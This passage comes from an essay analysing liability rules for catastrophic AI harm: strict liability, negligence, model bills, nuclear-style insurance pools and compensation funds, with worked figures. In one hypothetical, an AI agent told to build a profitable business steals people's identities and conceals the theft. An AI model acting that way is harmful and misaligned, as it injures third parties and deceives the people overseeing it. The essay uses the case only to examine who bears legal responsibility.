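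Critics doubt that jurors could estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil persuasively replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate before anyone has seen the system fail. Jurors' mistakes also matter less if they err in both directions, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

Weil also helped to design a more modest bill, Rhode Island's SB 358. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and conceals the theft. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen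 the agent's conduct.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wants states to apply strict liability to the largest disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that a state legislature could adopt. It would classify the development and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Developers would be liable without proof of fault if a model caused any of the following:

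- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths, injuries and property damage would count whether they came from one event or accumulated over twelve months. Victims could collect all their damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Businesses that only used the model would not be liable under the Act, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost onto them.

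The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a summary published in July 2026, mainly argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The bill would solve that problem, but victims would still have to show which model hurt them.

The model bill's thresholds work in the opposite direction from those in Illinois's SB 3444, under which a careless developer would have escaped liability once 100 people were dead or seriously injured. Under the model bill, families have to prove negligence if fewer than 100 people die in a year, but if 100 or more die, none of the families do. It is odd for a family's burden of proof to depend on how many other people died, but this version at least does not reward the developer for a larger disaster.

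A more serious weakness is that the bill does not require insurance. It applies only to very large losses, which are the ones a developer is least likely to be able to pay. Strict liability would still matter if a company with $15 billion caused a $5 billion loss. But that company could lose at most $15 billion whether it caused a $50 billion loss or a $500 billion one.

### Negligence with advance regulation

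Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over the most capable models, but thinks lawsuits alone are inadequate. His argument about benefits that a developer cannot charge for is strongest when applied to a single decision, such as how readily a model should answer questions about the safe dose of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to stay safe, but a few will use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever that happens, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if answering was unreasonable.

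Weil would subsidise useful AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse this question, and that nobody could administer a separate subsidy for each kind of useful answer. He is right about ordinary harms, but his objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, such as the Future of Life Institute's bill, which would not apply to a single overdose. The bill might still discourage developers from releasing tools that find software flaws, since both attackers and defenders use them.

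Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether a court could find a developer negligent for releasing a model that no known precaution would have made safe. Weil expects courts to ask only whether the developer used well-established safety practices. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, releasing a model that nobody can make safe could be negligent. The decision shows that courts can reach this result, but not how often they would do so for a model that millions of people found useful.

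Ramakrishnan's other main argument concerns developers that could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. In his example, a developer with $5 billion chooses between three safety programmes for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the developer's average costs, assuming that victims can always prove their case and that safety spending does not come out of the $5 billion.

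| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Average cost under strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced programme is enough | Negligence, if only the comprehensive one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
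| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if a court would accept that as reasonable care, which supports Ramakrishnan's point. But under Judge Hand's formula, the court should require the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of harm on average. If the court does require it, the developer goes back to the basic programme. The comprehensive programme would free the developer from liability but cost $200 million, while doing nothing would lose it only $100 million on average.

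Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if the court requires less care than it should. Compulsory insurance would do better if insurers sold it. With $200 billion of cover, the comprehensive programme would cut the fair premium by $800 million more than the advanced one would, so the developer would choose the comprehensive programme. If insurers don't sell that cover, someone has to require the comprehensive programme before release.

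Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion and adds that liability can make a failing company more dangerous. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. He thinks a negligence standard reduces this danger but does not remove it, which is another reason he favours compulsory independent checks.

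Weil shares Shavell's concern that regulators know less than the firms they regulate, and adds that companies have little reason to do more than a rule requires. But he would accept some rules as long as they did not displace liability. Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that a developer could be liable even if it complied with the rules, but they disagree about what victims should have to prove and how much to rely on regulation.

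### How nuclear operators share the cost

Nuclear power has had capped liability since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Many people thought at the time that utilities would not build reactors without a limit on what they could owe. *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the section of federal law that contains the scheme, makes proof of financial cover a condition of a reactor's licence. The cover for large reactors has two layers.

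The first layer of nuclear accident coverage is private insurance of $500 million for each site. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the second layer requires all reactor owners in the pool to share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool has 95 reactors, including one in California that no longer operates. The two layers together provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise this to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

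The industry owes nothing above that amount. Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must waive most of their legal defences, including the defence that they were not at fault. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their losses, but up to the cap the rule works much like strict liability. An owner does not have to show that it behaved reasonably to keep the cap. This is the main difference from California's wildfire cap, which a utility can lose through its own conduct.

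An owner whose carelessness caused the accident pays no more per reactor into the second layer than any other owner. Liability therefore gives each owner only a weak reason to take care, so most of the pressure has to come from licensing, inspections and the prospect of losing an expensive plant.

Victims might also wait years for the money. An owner has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the second layer in full would take more than six years. Many wildfire victims can claim on their home insurance in the meantime, but victims of a nuclear accident could not, because ordinary American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

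The scheme worked well in its largest test. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But no accident's claims have exceeded the first layer, so nobody knows how well the shared pool would work. Damage to the public from Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

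### Adapting the nuclear model to AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar scheme for developers of frontier models, covering events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, nobody else would be liable to the victims, and every developer would have to carry insurance. The insurance is meant partly to counter overconfidence. The developers that most underestimate the danger are likely to move fastest, and with insurance they would have to pay for the risk before anything happens.

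Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so it matters less that a liability cap removes the owner's reason to worry about the worst accidents. Nobody can write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe, in his view, so developers should bear that risk themselves. Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays. A developer that must insure up to a legal cap well above its assets therefore has more at stake than if bankruptcy were the only limit. This is convincing only if the developer can buy the insurance. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful, but even $200 billion is about 20 times the largest policies that Weil described.

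The main objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. One underwriter might put the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 50. The first would charge at least $10 million a year and the second at least $200 million. A cautious insurer would charge close to the higher price or refuse to sell. The requirement could then amount to a ban on deployment, or to an exemption for whichever developer found the most optimistic insurer.

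Trout accepts that the loss data will be insufficient. He expects insurers to pool their money, study how an accident could happen, and inspect developers, as nuclear insurers do. Those insurers can price a rare event. A $1.5 million premium for $500 million of cover implies that they put the chance of a full payout at no more than 0.3% a year. But their inspectors are engineers who know how reactors fail, and auditors of AI models have no comparable knowledge of the worst dangers.

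Private nuclear insurers also provide only about 3% of the money available after an accident. They lose the same $500 million whether the accident causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so the nuclear record is weak evidence of how well insurers manage the largest risks.

The shared pool may be the better precedent. Because each owner could have to pay for another's accident, they all have a reason to watch each other. They set up a body that inspects plants and shares good practice. In a case that Trout cites, a utility ignored the body's warnings, and the body then sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator. Two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs. AI developers might watch each other in the same way, but they would have to show their methods to direct competitors.

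AI losses may also be harder to spread. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue 2026) uses AI financial advice as its example of an uninsurable risk, because a market fall hurts every client at once. A flaw in one widely used model could similarly cause losses for thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas a reactor accident usually begins at one site.

### A $50 billion loss

Suppose an AI agent disrupts hospitals and payment systems across several states and causes $50 billion of losses. Its developer can pay $15 billion, including its insurance. The victims have a 60% chance of proving that the developer's model caused their losses. If they succeed, they have a 50% chance of also proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The rules then work as follows:

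- Under negligence, the victims must prove both cause and lack of care.
- Under strict liability, they need to prove only cause.
- Under an immunity for developers that publish safety reports, like the one in SB 3444, they must prove cause and recklessness. A fifth of the cases in which they could prove lack of care are also reckless.
- Under a presumption of care for certified developers, they must prove cause and overcome the presumption, which lowers their chance of proving lack of care from 50% to 30%.
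- Under a fund like California's, they need to prove only cause. The developer pays the first $5 billion and the fund pays the other $45 billion. If a regulator later finds that the developer took too little care, which also has a 50% chance, the developer repays the fund up to a cap of $5 billion.

The last two columns show the results if the chance of proving lack of care were 20% instead of 50%, and the chances of proving recklessness and overcoming the presumption fell in proportion. The sums are averages that exclude legal fees and contributions to the fund.

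| Rule | Chance that victims win | Victims receive | Developer pays | Victims receive, at 20% | Developer pays, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 30% | $4.5bn | $4.5bn | $1.8bn | $1.8bn |
| Strict liability | 60% | $9bn | $9bn | $9bn | $9bn |
| Immunity for published reports | 6% | $0.9bn | $0.9bn | $0.4bn | $0.4bn |
| Presumption from certification | 18% | $2.7bn | $2.7bn | $1.1bn | $1.1bn |
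| Fund with capped repayment | 60% | $30bn | $4.5bn | $30bn | $3.6bn |

Under the first four rules, victims who win share $15 billion, or 30 cents for every dollar they lost. Those rules change how often victims are paid, but none increases what the developer can pay. Even the nuclear industry's full $16.3 billion would cover only 33 cents of each dollar lost. The fourth premise therefore fails under every rule except the fund, which satisfies it only because somebody else has supplied $45 billion.

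On these figures, the developer expects to pay the same under the fund as under negligence, but the victims receive more than six times as much. The remaining $25.5 billion comes from whoever paid into the fund.

When lack of care is harder to prove, victims receive the same amount under strict liability or the fund, but less than half as much under the other rules. A legislature that expects developers' conduct to stay hard to inspect therefore has a good reason to choose a rule that pays victims without requiring that proof.

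Every row depends on the chance of proving causation. If that chance fell from 60% to 15%, all the averages would fall by three-quarters, including what victims receive from the fund. A fund could avoid this by paying victims once they had shown that some AI model caused the harm, even if they couldn't identify whose, but it would then often have no developer to charge.

The fund's size also matters to the developer. If the fund held only $20 billion, the victims would still be owed $25 billion after the developer had paid its first $5 billion. As in California, they could claim the rest from the developer, which would then lose its remaining $10 billion even if it had been careful. A fund that is too small therefore leaves the developer in much the same position as under strict liability.

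### Which rule would make the developer more careful

In this example, the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. A precaution that costs $40 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $250 million of harm a year. How much the developer saves by taking the precaution depends partly on whether a court or regulator would know about it. If it would, we assume that taking the precaution clears the developer of carelessness.

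| Rule | Developer's yearly saving, if nobody else knows of the precaution | Yearly saving, if taking it proves reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $22.5 million | $45 million |
| Strict liability | $45 million | $45 million |
| Immunity for published reports | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| Presumption from certification | $13.5 million | $27 million |
| Fund with capped repayment | $22.5 million | $30 million |

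Only strict liability leads the developer to take the precaution in both cases. Negligence does so only if the precaution is well known. The immunity and the presumption do so in neither case, so replacing negligence with either would reduce care, the opposite of what the fifth premise requires. A certificate could still improve care if the certifier insisted on this precaution, but a legislature could also require it directly.

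The fund also gives the developer too little financial incentive to take the precaution, although it is by far the best rule for victims. A larger first payment would fix this. If the developer had to pay the first $12 billion and might have to repay another $3 billion, the precaution would save it at least $40.5 million a year, just enough to justify the cost. Victims would still receive the full $50 billion.

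The fifth premise also covers the supply of useful products. Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability when there was almost no commercial nuclear industry, whereas AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems under ordinary negligence law. This spending is strong evidence that the AI industry as a whole can exist without a cap, although liability could still suppress particular useful features, as Ramakrishnan worries.

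### Who would pay into an AI fund

California can fill its Wildfire Fund because households that dislike the charge on their bills cannot easily switch to another company's grid. The utilities commission sets the price, so it can also stop shareholders from passing their half on to customers.

An AI fund would have no captive customers like those of a utility. Collecting $45 billion over 15 years would take $3 billion a year before investment returns, or 3% of sales if the covered developers sold $100 billion a year. But customers could switch to a foreign developer or download an open-weight model, and if half of those sales were lost, the rate would have to double to 6%. No regulator sets AI prices, so the state also could not ensure that shareholders bore part of the cost.

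Charging developers after a disaster, as the nuclear scheme does, would avoid collecting money in advance, but there are far fewer developers than reactors. Ramakrishnan names five leading companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Splitting $45 billion equally would cost each $9 billion, about 57 times the basic charge for one reactor. The disaster might also force all five to withdraw similar models, so their income could fall just as they had to pay. A government could guarantee the money instead, but taxpayers would then bear much of the risk.

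Sharing the cost fairly would also be difficult, because AI has no simple measure of danger like a utility's miles of line in fire-prone areas. A fund could base contributions on sales or computing power, but these measure a developer's size better than the danger of its models. A small company that published a dangerous model's weights for free might pay almost nothing.

Finally, someone has to argue that a careless developer should repay the fund. In California, customer groups do this because their members pay if the utility does not. AI customers who could switch to another product would have much less reason to spend years on such a case, so the state would probably have to pay for an advocate.
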